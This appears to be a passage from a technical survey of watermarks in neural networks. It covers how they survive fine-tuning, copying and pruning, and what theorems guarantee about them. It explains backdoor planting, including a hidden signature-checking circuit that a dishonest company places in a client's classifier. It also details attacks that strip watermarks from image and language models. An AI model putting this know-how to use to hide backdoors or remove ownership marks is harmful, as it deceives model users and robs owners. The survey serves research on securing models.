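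Their remedy is to make the network represent both kinds of input alike. The owner takes images from one class, adds a secret pattern and labels them as a second, target class. Training then pushes the network's internal representations of these images towards those of genuine images from the target class. The soft nearest neighbour loss S measures how well the two groups mix. For N representations zᵢ in a layer, it is

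S = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [ Σ over j in i's group of exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/T) / Σ over all k of exp(−‖zᵢ − zₖ‖²/T) ]

Both inner sums leave out i, and T sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. Suppose T = 1 and a point has two neighbours, one from its own group at a squared distance of 1 and one from the other group at a squared distance of 4. The fraction is 0.95, so the point contributes 0.05. If the neighbour from the other group moves to a squared distance of 1, the fraction falls to 0.5 and the contribution rises to 0.69. A high S therefore means the groups are mixed. On batches that contain marked images, the owner minimises the ordinary loss minus κS, with κS summed over the layers. κ sets how strongly training rewards mixing.

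Jia and colleagues mainly wanted the watermark to survive copying, in which a thief trains a new network on the marked network's answers to ordinary inputs. The table compares entangled watermarks with ordinary trigger-set watermarks. Each watermark figure is the share of marked inputs the copy assigns to the target class, minus the same share for an unmarked network.

| Task | Accuracy of marked network: ordinary / entangled | Watermark in the copy: ordinary / entangled |
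|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.0% / 98.9% | 0.3% / 65.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 90.5% / 90.3% | 9.0% / 58.1% |
| Spoken commands | 98.1% / 97.5% | 3.6% / 41.7% |
| Clothing, deeper network | 91.6% / 88.3% | 5.7% / 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% / 85.4% | 7.8% / 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.1% / 53.9% | 8.3% / 21.6% |

Entangling lowered accuracy by 0.81 points on average. Even with the weakest result, on CIFAR-10, an owner can prove with 95% confidence that a model was copied, using just under 100 queries. But the method worked best on the simplest tasks. In the deeper clothing network, it lowered accuracy by over three points, and less than half as much of the watermark survived. Training also took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation.

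Pruning provides the best evidence that the watermark depends on the same neurons as the task. When Jia and colleagues removed the neurons that ordinary inputs activated least, accuracy had fallen by more than 40 points by the time the watermark dropped below 20%. Retraining after pruning let the attacker weaken the watermark with less loss of accuracy, though the watermark stayed near 20% until accuracy began to fall. However, this retraining used labels from the marked network, which carry traces of the watermark, so the result is weak evidence about retraining with independently labelled data.

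The watermark's resistance to removal also depends partly on secrecy. An attacker who knew everything except the owner's pair of classes had to guess it from the 90 possible pairs of ten classes. A wrong guess cut the watermark in copies of the clothing network from 49% to 23%, and a correct guess cut it to 6%. Jia and colleagues accept that anyone who learns the full settings can remove the watermark completely.

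In the transfer-learning test, a copy of a German traffic-sign network was trained on American signs for as many epochs as the original training. Retraining only the final layers gave 98.25% accuracy on the new signs and left the watermark unaffected. Retraining every layer gave 98.56% and weakened the watermark more at higher learning rates, but the network lost what it had learned from the German signs before it lost the watermark. The two tasks are very similar, so most of the features that the watermark shares with German signs are also useful for American ones.

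### Triggers made from ordinary images

In *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) build the trigger from features the task already uses. They combine two training images from different classes, such as a car and a cat, and assign the result to a third class. One version puts the two images in opposite corners of a larger white canvas. A less conspicuous version blends them pixel by pixel, so in an equal blend, pixel values of 200 and 100 become 150. They also switch off a random selection of the network's weights at each training step, which spreads the watermark across the network.

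The watermark did not noticeably reduce accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy rose from about 66% to over 69%, probably because switching off weights also helps a network generalise.

Wen and colleagues compared their watermarks with earlier ones on CIFAR-10. They trained each network further for 200 epochs, either on more images of the original kind or on images from CIFAR-100:

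| Watermark | After fine-tuning on the original task | After transfer to CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adi's abstract images | 84.2% | 41.0% |
| Entangled | 96.0% | 63.7% |
| Function-coupled, two corners | 100% | 82.2% |
| Function-coupled, blended | 100% | 86.7% |

The entangled watermark had started at 87%, so fine-tuning on the original task strengthened it. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary images also reinforces the features those images share with the watermark. They designed their own watermark to benefit from the same effect.

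These were mild tests. The fine-tuning sets held only 1,000 to 2,000 images, so even 200 epochs amounted to at most eight passes through the full CIFAR-10 training set. The learning rate for transfer was between 0.00001 and 0.0001. As the earlier sections showed, some watermarks that survive low rates disappear at higher ones.

The argument also has a gap, because a network needs to recognise cars and cats, but its ordinary task does not require it to put a blend of the two in a third class. Fine-tuning can change the class it gives the blend while preserving the features. The fine-tuning tests cannot show whether this would lower accuracy, because the watermark never fell below 100%.

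The harsher tests damaged the task more than the watermark, which is the reverse of what the claim needs. When Wen and colleagues pruned 90% of the weights, average accuracy fell by more than 30 points but the watermark stayed above 90%. They explain that the watermark needs much less of the network's capacity than the task does. This durability is useful to an owner, but it doesn't show that losing the watermark would harm the task. The coupling also doesn't stop piracy, since a second function-coupled watermark reached 100% too and left the first intact.

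### WAPITI and a fine-tuned skill

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAPITI*, claim to tie a text watermark to a skill that a language model has gained through fine-tuning. They first distil the watermark into the base model and record how each weight changes. They then add those changes to a version of the model that somebody has already fine-tuned:

marked skilled model = skilled model + λ(marked base − base)

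If a weight is 0.30 in the base model, 0.32 in the marked base and 0.50 in the mathematics model, then with λ = 1 it becomes 0.52.

This avoids a problem that Chen and colleagues met when they tried to use training to combine a watermark with mathematical skill. With all three methods they tried, the model solved almost none of the school problems in GSM8K, a standard test. With WAPITI, scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. The green-list watermark in the Llama-2-7B mathematics model had an AUROC (the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one) of 0.92. For Pythia-1.4B, a smaller chat model, it was 0.61, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give.

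To test whether the watermark could be removed, Chen and colleagues trained watermarked mathematics and question-answering models on general web text. After 400 steps, both the watermark and the models' skill at their original tasks had declined considerably. The team concludes that WAPITI ties the two together, so an attacker cannot remove the watermark without ruining the skill.

A simpler explanation is that training on web text harms the watermark and the model's mathematical skill separately. Web text contains no watermark, so it trains the bias away, and it contains few worked solutions to school problems, so the model gets worse at solving them. The experiment lacks a control in which an unmarked mathematics model is trained on the same text. If that model's skill fell just as fast, the watermark would not be the cause of the decline.

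Two other facts about the method are evidence against a bond between the watermark and the skill. Chen and colleagues found that the weight changes that carry the watermark are almost at right angles to those that carry the skill. They use this to explain why adding the watermark leaves the skill intact, but it also suggests that removing the watermark could do the same. The formula also guarantees that an unmarked model with the full skill exists, because the owner started with it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the added weight changes must stay secret, since anyone who had them could remove them.

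Fine-tuning on worked solutions without a watermark would probably maintain or improve the model's mathematical accuracy while weakening the watermark in its mathematical answers. Chen and colleagues did not test this on a WAPITI model. In their closest experiment, they trained a watermarked Llama-2-7B on GSM8K for 129 steps. This left almost no detectable watermark, but the model also solved almost no problems, whereas the existing mathematics model solved about 40%. Training on mathematics problems shouldn't destroy the ability to solve them, so the training itself may have gone wrong.

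Scharff and colleagues provide better evidence. Training on mathematics left their distilled green-list watermark rarely detectable in mathematical answers. WAPITI transfers the same kind of watermark, and nothing in its design would protect the watermark from the same training.

### Eleven schemes under attack

For most of these designs, the inventors ran the first tests and chose the attacks. In 2021, Lukas and colleagues tested eleven schemes, including Adi's, Uchida's and the entangled watermark, against the same set of attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

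They counted a removal as successful if the watermark fell below its detection threshold and the model's accuracy fell by no more than five points. Since most of the original papers gave no threshold, they tested random keys on 20 to 30 unmarked networks and set each threshold so that about 5% of unmarked cases would exceed it. The attacker and the owner could each choose their best settings, so a scheme could not fail just because its owner had configured it badly.

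None of the eleven schemes withstood every attack. No single attack from the earlier literature removed all eleven watermarks, but a combination of two attacks did. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each scheme lowered accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, removing the entangled watermark lowered accuracy by three points, and removing any other lowered it by at most two.

The entangled watermark was therefore the hardest to remove on the more difficult task. On ImageNet, it also survived every attack that modified the marked network's weights, as well as copying into an untrained network of the same design. It failed when Lukas and colleagues copied the marked network's behaviour into a network already trained on other images. They call this transfer learning, but unlike in the traffic-sign experiment, the final weights do not come from the marked network. The result is a concern for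 an owner worried about copying, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a user retrains the marked network for a new task.

If the limit had been two points instead of five, the entangled watermark would have counted as robust on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, where the networks were about 94% accurate, losing five points would nearly double the number of errors, and many buyers would reject such a network. But the actual losses on CIFAR-10 were far smaller, so a stricter limit would not have changed the verdict there.

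Computation was hardly an obstacle. Lukas and colleagues put the cost of rented computing time at $43 for training an ImageNet network from scratch and about $10 for the cheaper copying attack. Data was harder to get, since a successful copy on ImageNet needed at least half a million images, though the attacker did not have to label them.

Later evaluations have not supported the claim. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) reports that no existing removal method defeated every watermark and backdoor it was tried on, much as Lukas and colleagues had found for single attacks. The paper then introduces a stronger method, which neutralised all the backdoors tested. Ngo and colleagues note that most trigger-set schemes are claimed to be robust with little theoretical support.

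### Watermarks as memorised errors

Lukas and colleagues also noticed that some networks, including some with entangled watermarks, had stopped recognising an entire class. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, losing one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so they recommend checking each class separately.

In *Reliable Model Watermarking*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue that many watermarks last because they do this damage. They built a deliberately crude watermark by training the network very often to label unaltered images from one CIFAR-100 class as another. It survived copying better than the leading designs they compared it with. At the extreme, the network mislabelled everything in the source class, which lowered its overall accuracy by about one percentage point. This watermark scores very well on average accuracy and survival, even though the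 network can no longer recognise one of its hundred classes.

A conventional trigger set teaches the network to make particular mistakes. To make them last, training has to spread them to similar inputs, and a different kind of attacker can then exploit them. Zhu and colleagues call this the robustness pitfall. They tried two evasion attacks, which alter an image slightly so that the network misclassifies it, on networks trained on ten ImageNet classes. One applied the same pattern to every image and changed fewer than 0.5% of the pixels. The other was tailored to each image and changed fewer than 0.1%.

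| Watermark | Ordinary accuracy | Single-pattern attack succeeds | Tailored attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 2.4% | 32.4% |
| Entangled | 95.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| MEA-Defender | 87.9% | 67.1% | 80.1% |
| Margin-based | 89.8% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| Zhu's correct answers | 98.0% | 2.5% | 21.2% |

The entangled watermark lowered ordinary accuracy by little more than two points but made the network far easier to fool. MEA-Defender, like the function-coupled watermark, uses triggers that mix images from two classes. The margin-based scheme trains the network to keep its trigger answers far from the boundary between classes. In the tests reported in *Class-feature Watermark*, MEA-Defender and the margin-based scheme each lowered accuracy by more than ten points, while the entangled watermark lowered it by 1.5. The very small accuracy loss from Wen's watermark may therefore be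 partly due to its easier tests or to the random switching-off of weights.

For their own watermark, Zhu and colleagues train the network to give correct answers on unusually hard images, which they synthesise with an image generator. Removing the watermark should therefore make the network worse at a useful task. But a good unmarked network might also get these images right, so the owner keeps a second set of hard images that the marked network gets wrong. The test subtracts accuracy on the second set from accuracy on the first. An excellent unmarked network would do well on both and score near zero.

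This makes the watermark less harmful, but it also means an honest user could weaken it by improving the model. If further training makes the network better at hard images in general, it will start to get the second set right and the difference will shrink.

### When the task changes

The curvature example in the section on fine-tuning suggests that a watermark that depends on a task's features should last while users fine-tune the model on that task and weaken when they fine-tune it on another.

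Wen's results only partly fit this. The entangled watermark fell from 96% after fine-tuning on the original task to 64% after transfer, and the function-coupled ones fell from 100% to between 82% and 87%. But Adi's watermark, which uses abstract images that share little with the task, fell further, from 84% to 41%. A scheme that overlays patterns on training images kept 70%, more than the entangled watermark. So coupling doesn't always make a watermark less able to survive a change of task. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are similar collections of small photographs, and a watermark that shares features with the original task may benefit as long as the new task still uses them.

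Retraining on a more distant task should be a harder test of the watermark. Wen and colleagues also retrained a CIFAR-10 network to read digits and a CIFAR-100 network to classify Tiny-ImageNet. The watermark stayed above 70%, but accuracy on the original tasks fell by more than 30 points. That loss would not deter someone who now only wants to read digits. None of these studies tested the trade-off directly, which would require varying κ, the strength of entanglement, and retraining each network on increasingly distant tasks.

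An owner could ask users to keep training the model on its original task. Ngo and colleagues propose that the owner give authorised clients part of the original training data to mix with their own, so that they help preserve the watermark without seeing the triggers. The client's own data also stays private. But the owner has to share training data, and the client has to use computation on a task they may no longer need. The arrangement also doesn't protect against someone who downloads the weights and ignores the request.

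## What has been proved about permanent watermarks

New attacks have overturned many experimental claims that a watermark resists removal. A proof could rule out such attacks, but it can't cover every attacker, because someone with enough data and computing power can train a new network from scratch. Each theorem about permanent watermarks therefore limits how attackers may change the weights, how far they may move them, what they know, or how much they can compute. If people want to retrain a model, a guarantee is useful only if ordinary fine-tuning stays within those limits.

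### A network that gradient descent cannot change

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and hides a backdoor in it. The client may fine-tune the classifier, so the company wants the backdoor to survive gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for any network N there is a network N′ with the same output on every input and a gradient of zero for every loss. N′ has one more layer than N and is about three times as large. Gradient descent therefore never changes the weights of N′, whatever the data or the learning rate, so a watermark in N′ would survive any number of steps.

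N′ consists of three copies of N side by side and a final node that takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and the final node outputs 1 if the sum is at least 1.5. Changing a single weight in one copy can change only that copy's output, so a 3–0 vote becomes 2–1 at worst and the result stays the same. If the changed weight belongs to the final node, the three copies still give identical outputs, so their sum is 0 or 3, and moving the cut-off from 1.5 to 1 or 2 makes no difference. Changing any single weight therefore leaves the output of N′ unchanged, so every entry of the gradient is zero.

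The formal proof treats a network as a system of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a cut-off and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent could not have trained such a network anyway, because a tiny change to a weight almost never changes the output. Practical networks use units whose outputs change gradually, so gradient descent can train them. Adding a hard vote over three copies of a practical network would also block the gradient, but users would get yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities.

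The guarantee covers only gradient descent. Changing the same weight in two copies at once can change the vote. A user who inspects the network can also delete two copies and the voting node, then fine-tune the remaining copy as usual, which leaves any watermark in it as vulnerable to removal as before. A user who leaves the network intact cannot fine-tune it by gradient descent at all, so the watermark is permanent because the network has lost the trainability the user wanted.

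One of the backdoors in the same paper comes closer to what an owner needs. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key is used to sign messages and a public key lets anyone check the signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues place a signature-checking circuit next to the classifier. The circuit reads part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. It overrides the classifier if the signature is valid and leaves the classifier's answer unchanged otherwise. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. An owner could use this as a watermark by producing such inputs on demand.

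Ordinary training data contains no valid signatures, so the circuit rejects every example. If the circuit ends in a threshold gate or a ReLU (a unit that outputs zero for any negative input), its slope is zero on all those examples and no gradient reaches the weights inside it. The classifier beside it can still learn, so a network can be trainable even if ordinary training leaves part of it unchanged.

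However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the circuit from someone reading the weights, and anyone who finds it can remove it without harming the classifier. They suggest that obfuscation might make this harder but do not prove it. Fine-tuning can also damage the circuit by accident. Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step even when its gradient is zero. A user who replaces the last layers for a new task may also disconnect the circuit.

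### Filter components that stay fixed

The method by Tang and colleagues, which writes the watermark into differences between a filter's weights, also leaves most of the network free to learn. Their theorems show which differences stay fixed and how fast the others change.

Take a filter with only three weights, w₀, w₁ and w₂. Its frequency component at a third of a cycle per position is

F = w₀ + w₁e^(2πi/3) + w₂e^(4πi/3)

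The multipliers 1, e^(2πi/3) and e^(4πi/3) are evenly spaced around the unit circle in the complex plane, so they sum to zero. A gradient step on uniform input adds the same amount to all three weights and therefore leaves F unchanged. For a K by K filter, Tang and colleagues prove the same for every component whose horizontal or vertical frequency is a non-zero multiple of 1/K. The result is exact and holds for any loss and any number of steps, but only if the input is completely uniform.

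Images and the features that networks compute from them have edges and textures. For such inputs, Tang and colleagues derive how strongly each wave in the input can change each component of the filter. In one dimension, with an input M positions wide, an input wave of frequency u′ affects the component at frequency u in proportion to

|sin(Kπ(u − u′)/M) / sin(π(u − u′)/M)|

This coefficient reaches its maximum, K, when the two frequencies are equal. With K = 3, M = 9 and u = 3, a uniform input (u′ = 0) gives zero, as the theorem requires. The slowest non-uniform wave (u′ = 1) gives 1.35, or 45% of the maximum. For an input 99 positions wide, the corresponding figure is about 4%. So "approximately fixed" describes wide inputs well, but not the small grids found deep inside many image networks.

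Tang and colleagues meet the condition with a filter instead of relying on natural inputs. They put the watermark in a separate module that runs alongside part of the network, and the filter removes all but the lowest frequencies from the module's input. This input is therefore always smooth but not uniform, so only the approximate result applies.

In their tests, the approximation was good enough. They trained two image networks on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 or Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. After each of the four runs, every marked component still pointed in almost exactly its original direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.995). The marked networks also reached slightly higher accuracy on the new tasks than unmarked ones, so the watermark did not hinder retraining.

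Tang and colleagues prove that the owner can still recognise the mark after two kinds of deliberate edit. An attacker can multiply one layer's weights by a constant and divide the next layer's by the same constant, or reorder the filters. Neither edit changes the network's outputs. The proof does not cover other deliberate edits, such as writing new numbers into the module. In networks without further protection, that edit left accuracy unchanged to two decimal places on all four datasets tested.

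Tang and colleagues add further protection through training. They give the network a spare class and train it to put every image there when the module's weights are disturbed. Overwriting then cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 90% to 44% in one network and from 92% to 72% in the other. Across the datasets, the marked networks were about one to four points less accurate than unmarked ones. The researchers measured the damage straight after the overwriting and did not let the attacker repair the network by fine-tuning. The theorem therefore supports durability, but the evidence for resistance to removal comes from this experiment. The conference version, *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Fingerprinting to Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), calls the same deliberately embedded mark a "fingerprint".

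### A certificate that holds within a fixed distance

*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee that holds against any edit that moves the weights less than a certain distance in total, even if the attacker knows the trigger set.

It depends on a different way of testing for the watermark. The owner makes many copies of the suspect network, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of each copy, and takes the median trigger-set accuracy. Suppose an attacker has moved the weights by a distance ε. The cloud of noisy copies around the new weights overlaps with the cloud around the old ones, which limits how much the results can differ. Bansal and colleagues show that the median after the attack is at least as high as a lower percentile before it, namely the fraction

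Φ(−ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε and σ are both 1, this fraction is about 0.16. So if at least 84% of the noisy copies of the original network give the assigned label to half the trigger images or more, the median stays at half or more after any attack of length 1.

The noisy copies pass only if the owner adds noise to the weights while embedding the trigger set. This doubled the training time and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 86.0%. The table gives the guarantee for images stamped with text, estimated from 10,000 noisy copies. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which Bansal and colleagues changed the weights to lower ordinary accuracy as much as possible.

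| Distance moved | Guaranteed trigger accuracy | Ordinary accuracy after the most damaging move found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 80.5% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 76.2% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 67.1% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 56.1% |

Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 moved the weights by 2.85 in the first epoch at a learning rate of 0.0001, and by 19.93 at a rate of 0.001. At those speeds, an ordinary user would move the weights outside a certified radius of 1 after about a third of an epoch at the lower rate or a twentieth at the higher rate, and the certificate would no longer apply.

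Bansal and colleagues nevertheless consider the radius substantial. Moving the weights by 1.8 can reduce the network's accuracy to 8%, so they see no point in certifying a larger radius. But accuracy falls that far when the weights move in the most damaging direction. Fine-tuning at the higher rate moved them eleven times as far in a single epoch, in directions that help with the task. As in the earlier curvature example, distance is a poor measure of damage when some directions are steep and others flat. A sphere of radius 1.8 includes ruined networks and excludes many useful ones that an attacker could reach.

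More noise extends the guarantee but lowers ordinary accuracy. Raising σ from 1 to 1.2 increased the guaranteed trigger accuracy at distance 1 from 51% to 98%, while ordinary accuracy fell to 84.2%. With σ = 1.5, training failed unless Bansal and colleagues changed other settings. This method seems far from being able to guarantee a radius of 20.

The noisy test sometimes kept passing well beyond the certified distance. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.001, it still measured 100% trigger accuracy, compared with only 11% for the same network without noise. On CIFAR-100, both figures fell to zero. The 100% is hard to interpret without a control, because all the stamped images share one label and the embedding procedure never trains the noisy copies to classify ordinary photographs correctly. If the noisy copies gave that label to every image, they would score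 100% without recognising the stamp. The certificate guarantees only that trigger accuracy stays high, and Bansal and colleagues assume separately that high trigger accuracy indicates ownership.

### A random bias that the attacker does not know

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, allow the attacker to move the weights any distance but limit what the attacker knows. Theirs is the output-bias scheme described earlier. Write w* for the list of original biases, one for each of the n tokens in the vocabulary, and Δ for a secret list of random numbers with standard deviation ε. The owner releases the model with biases w* + Δ. Given a suspect model with biases z, the owner multiplies each entry of z − w* by the corresponding entry of Δ and adds up the products:

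score = (z − w*)·Δ

An independent model should score near zero, while an unmodified copy scores Δ·Δ, which is about ε²n. The watermark counts as present if the score exceeds a fixed fraction of that value, say half.

With n = 100 and ε = 1, the secret list Δ has a length of about 10, and an untouched copy scores about 100. To remove the mark, an attacker must halve the score, to 50. An attacker who knows Δ can subtract half of it, a move of length 5. An attacker who doesn't know Δ has to guess a direction, and a random move of length 5 typically changes the score by only about 5, up or down. Changing it by 50 takes a random move of about length 50, ten times as far, and half of such moves raise the score. With n = 10,000, the informed attacker moves about 50 and the uninformed one about 5,000, a hundred times as far. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right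 angles to Δ, so most of a random move has no effect on the score.

Embedding the mark moves the biases by a distance of order ε√n. By the theorem, an attacker with more than a negligible chance of removing it must end up at a distance of order εn/√(log n) from the original biases. The logarithm allows for lucky guesses. Christ and colleagues measure loss of quality by this distance, so within their model removing the mark also ruins the text.

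The main assumption is that, after seeing the released biases, the attacker's beliefs about the original values w* follow a normal distribution centred on the released values, with standard deviation ε. The attacker therefore has no information about which biases the owner raised and which they lowered.

A second theorem concerns detection from text. The owner adds up the entries of Δ for all the distinct tokens in a passage, and marked text should give a high total because the model favours tokens with positive entries. The proof also requires that the text contain enough distinct tokens, that enough of them come from places where many words would fit, and that the attacker change only the output biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that an attacker who could succeed by changing other weights could also work out how to succeed by changing the biases alone, but they leave a proof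 for later work.

The text guarantee can be weak for short passages. Christ and colleagues bound the chance of missing a marked text with T distinct tokens by about exp(−ε⁴T). With ε = 0.3 and 100 distinct tokens, the bound is 0.44, so the test could miss nearly half of such texts. Most of the 300-token responses in their experiments had fewer than 100 distinct tokens. In practice, the test caught at least 80% of responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter model when ε was 0.5 or more.

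They also simulated removing the watermark from a 6.7-billion-parameter model by adding more random noise to the biases. With ε = 1 and noise twice as strong as the watermark, the text's quality score fell to zero, while the test still detected the watermark in at least half of the responses. This agrees with the theorem, but the theorem already shows that random noise is an inefficient attack.

Real attackers usually know more than the theorem assumes. Prominent open models have no output bias, so an attacker knows that the original biases w* are zero and can delete the mark. Even if the original biases were unknown, the attacker could compare the model's word frequencies with those of ordinary writing. A bias of +0.5 multiplies a token's odds by about 1.65, so tokens that the model uses unusually often probably have positive entries in Δ. Each step of fine-tuning on ordinary text updates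 the model based on the same comparison, which is consistent with the rapid loss of this mark that Gloaguen and colleagues measured. That loss doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the attacker lacks the knowledge that the user's training data provides.

Distance can also overstate the loss of quality. With 10,000 tokens, adding 50 to every bias is an edit of length 5,000, but it changes none of the model's probabilities because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Christ and colleagues exclude such cases from their text theorem by assuming that the attacker's changes leave the softmax total roughly the same.

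### How an owner loses the advantage of secrecy

The protection in Christ's theorem depends entirely on the attacker not knowing Δ, so anything that reveals part of Δ weakens it. Marking each customer's copy differently is one way to reveal it. Suppose two customers with independently marked copies average their biases. This halves each secret shift, so each owner's score falls from ε²n to about half of that, right at the cut-off in the example above. With ten copies, it falls to a tenth. Averaging also brings the biases closer to the original ones, because the random shifts partly cancel, so the customers get a better model with a weaker mark. The theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes the attacker has only one marked copy.

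Offering the test to others creates a similar problem. If a service reports the score of any model submitted to it, an attacker can raise one bias at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. A yes-or-no answer also reveals information about the key when the score is close to the cut-off. Proving ownership in public reveals the key, just as it would reveal a trigger set. The owner can avoid this by showing the key only to a trusted examiner or by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier without revealing the key.

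Bansal's certificate and Goldwasser's zero gradient both hold even if the attacker knows everything about the mark. But the certificate covers only small changes to the weights, and the zero gradient protects only against gradient descent.

### Marks that leave the function unchanged

An owner might prefer a watermark that leaves the network's outputs unchanged. For instance, the order of the neurons within a layer could carry a message, because rearranging the neurons together with their connections does not change any output. But an attacker could erase that message by shuffling the neurons. More generally, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2012) proves that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, an attacker can remove any mark that leaves a program's function exactly unchanged.

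An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but is hard to understand. With indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same length and compute the same function, such as one that computes x + x and another that computes 2x.

Let C be an unmarked program and M its marked version, and pad C with idle instructions until it is as long as M. The attacker runs the obfuscator on M. Suppose the owner's test still found the mark in the obfuscated M with some noticeable probability. The test would almost never find a mark in the obfuscated C, because a useful test rarely gives false alarms. It could then efficiently tell the two obfuscated programs apart, which the obfuscator's security guarantee rules out. So the test must almost always fail to find the mark in the obfuscated M. The attacker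 doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the mark works. Barak and colleagues show that this attack rules out even a very weak form of security, which requires only that each attacker fail now and then.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that there is good reason to believe indistinguishability obfuscation exists, but that it remains far from practical. Even a practical version would poorly suit an attacker who wants to build on a stolen model, because obfuscation would probably turn the network into a vast program with no usable weights. The attacker could run this program but not fine-tune it in the usual way.

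The proof fails if M and C differ on even one input, because the obfuscator's guarantee applies only to programs that compute the same function. The owner's test can query that input, and obfuscation preserves the answer. Barak and colleagues suggest that the obfuscator might then help the owner, who could change the program's answer at one random input and obfuscate the result to hide where the change is. A trigger set works similarly, but it uses many inputs and does not hide them through obfuscation.

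The theorem therefore doesn't cover trigger sets or text watermarks, but that doesn't make them permanent. A thief may be satisfied with a program that agrees with the original on nearly all inputs, and Barak and colleagues remark that a good definition of watermarking should rule out such approximate copies too. Nor does the proof cover fine-tuning, which is meant to change what the network computes. Barak and colleagues also observe that an attacker who can learn a function exactly by querying the marked program can write a new, unmarked program for it without any obfuscation. This observation applies more directly to neural networks, since a thief can similarly train a new network on a marked network's answers.

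### Attackers with too little computing power

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker use any method, including fine-tuning, and limits only the attacker's computation. It proves that every learnable classification task admits at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack.

In this definition, a watermark consists of mistakes. The owner trains a network with an error rate of at most ε and then chooses a set of questions. Someone who trained a network independently, with resources like the owner's, can answer these questions with an error rate of at most 2ε. "Unremovable" means that a thief who starts from the marked network and has a limited computing budget can't get their error rate on the questions down to 2ε. The thief also can't distinguish the questions from ordinary inputs, so they can't refuse to answer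 them. If ε is 5%, for instance, the independent developer gets at most 10% of the questions wrong and the thief more than 10%.

An adversarial defence is a classifier that either answers most of an attacker's inputs correctly, whatever they are, or flags the attack. It does not flag ordinary inputs. A transferable attack is a set of inputs that look ordinary but cause too many errors in every classifier that someone with comparable resources could train.

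The proof sets up a game between an owner trying to embed a watermark and an opponent trying to remove it. Each chooses among all circuits with up to a certain number of elementary operations. There are finitely many such circuits, so the game has an equilibrium, a pair of possibly randomised strategies that neither player can improve on alone. If the opponent does well at equilibrium, their strategy can serve as a defence. A defender trains a classifier, runs the removal strategy on each batch of incoming questions, and raises the alarm if the strategy detects an attack or its answers differ too much from the classifier's. If the owner does well, the opponent cannot answer the owner's questions correctly. Those questions are a watermark if independent developers can answer them, and a transferable attack if nobody can.

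The limit on the attacker's computation is severe. If learning the task takes a circuit of size S, the watermark is unremovable only for attackers whose circuits are smaller than about √S/log S. Training Llama-2-7B, for example, took about 8 × 10²² operations, using the common estimate of six operations per weight for each token. The square root of that is about 3 × 10¹¹, enough to train on about seven more tokens, and dividing by the logarithm leaves enough for less than one token. The theorem concerns classification and leaves out constant factors, so these figures are only a rough guide for a language model, but they suggest that the guarantee covers only attackers who could hardly fine-tune at all.

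Głuch and colleagues also give examples in which more computation reverses the result. They construct tasks of complexity d, measured by the VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that the possible rules can label in every combination). For these tasks, an owner with a circuit of size about d/ε can embed a watermark that no attacker of size d/100 can remove. They also prove that tasks of this kind have a defence that works against every attacker, however powerful, if the defender can use computation polynomial in d and 1/ε. The two results are compatible because this defender has more computing power than the attacker in the watermark result. With that much computing power, the attacker could answer the owner's questions correctly or recognise them as a test.

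The theorem does not determine which of the three options holds for a practical task such as recognising traffic signs. The paper's example of a transferable attack uses a specially designed task in which half the inputs are encrypted, and the attacker hides difficult cases among them. The paper also shows that any task with a transferable attack must contain hard problems of a kind related to those in cryptography.

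As with Zhu's hard images, an honest user can remove this kind of watermark by improving the model, even if most of the weights barely change.

### A proof of ownership in a frozen random layer

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa hide a secret in the random weights that the owner draws before training. These weights form the network's first layer, which training never changes and which compresses an input of n numbers into a smaller list of m numbers. The owner picks a secret list of integers z and draws the weights so that they almost cancel when applied to z.

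Suppose one row of the layer is (0.62, −1.10, 0.47) and z is (1, 1, 1). The row's output is −0.01 for z, −2.70 for the input (3, 5, 2), and −2.71 for their sum, (4, 6, 3). If every row behaves this way, the network gives nearly the same output for any input x as for x + z. To prove ownership, the owner reveals z, and anyone can check with two queries that the network gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros.

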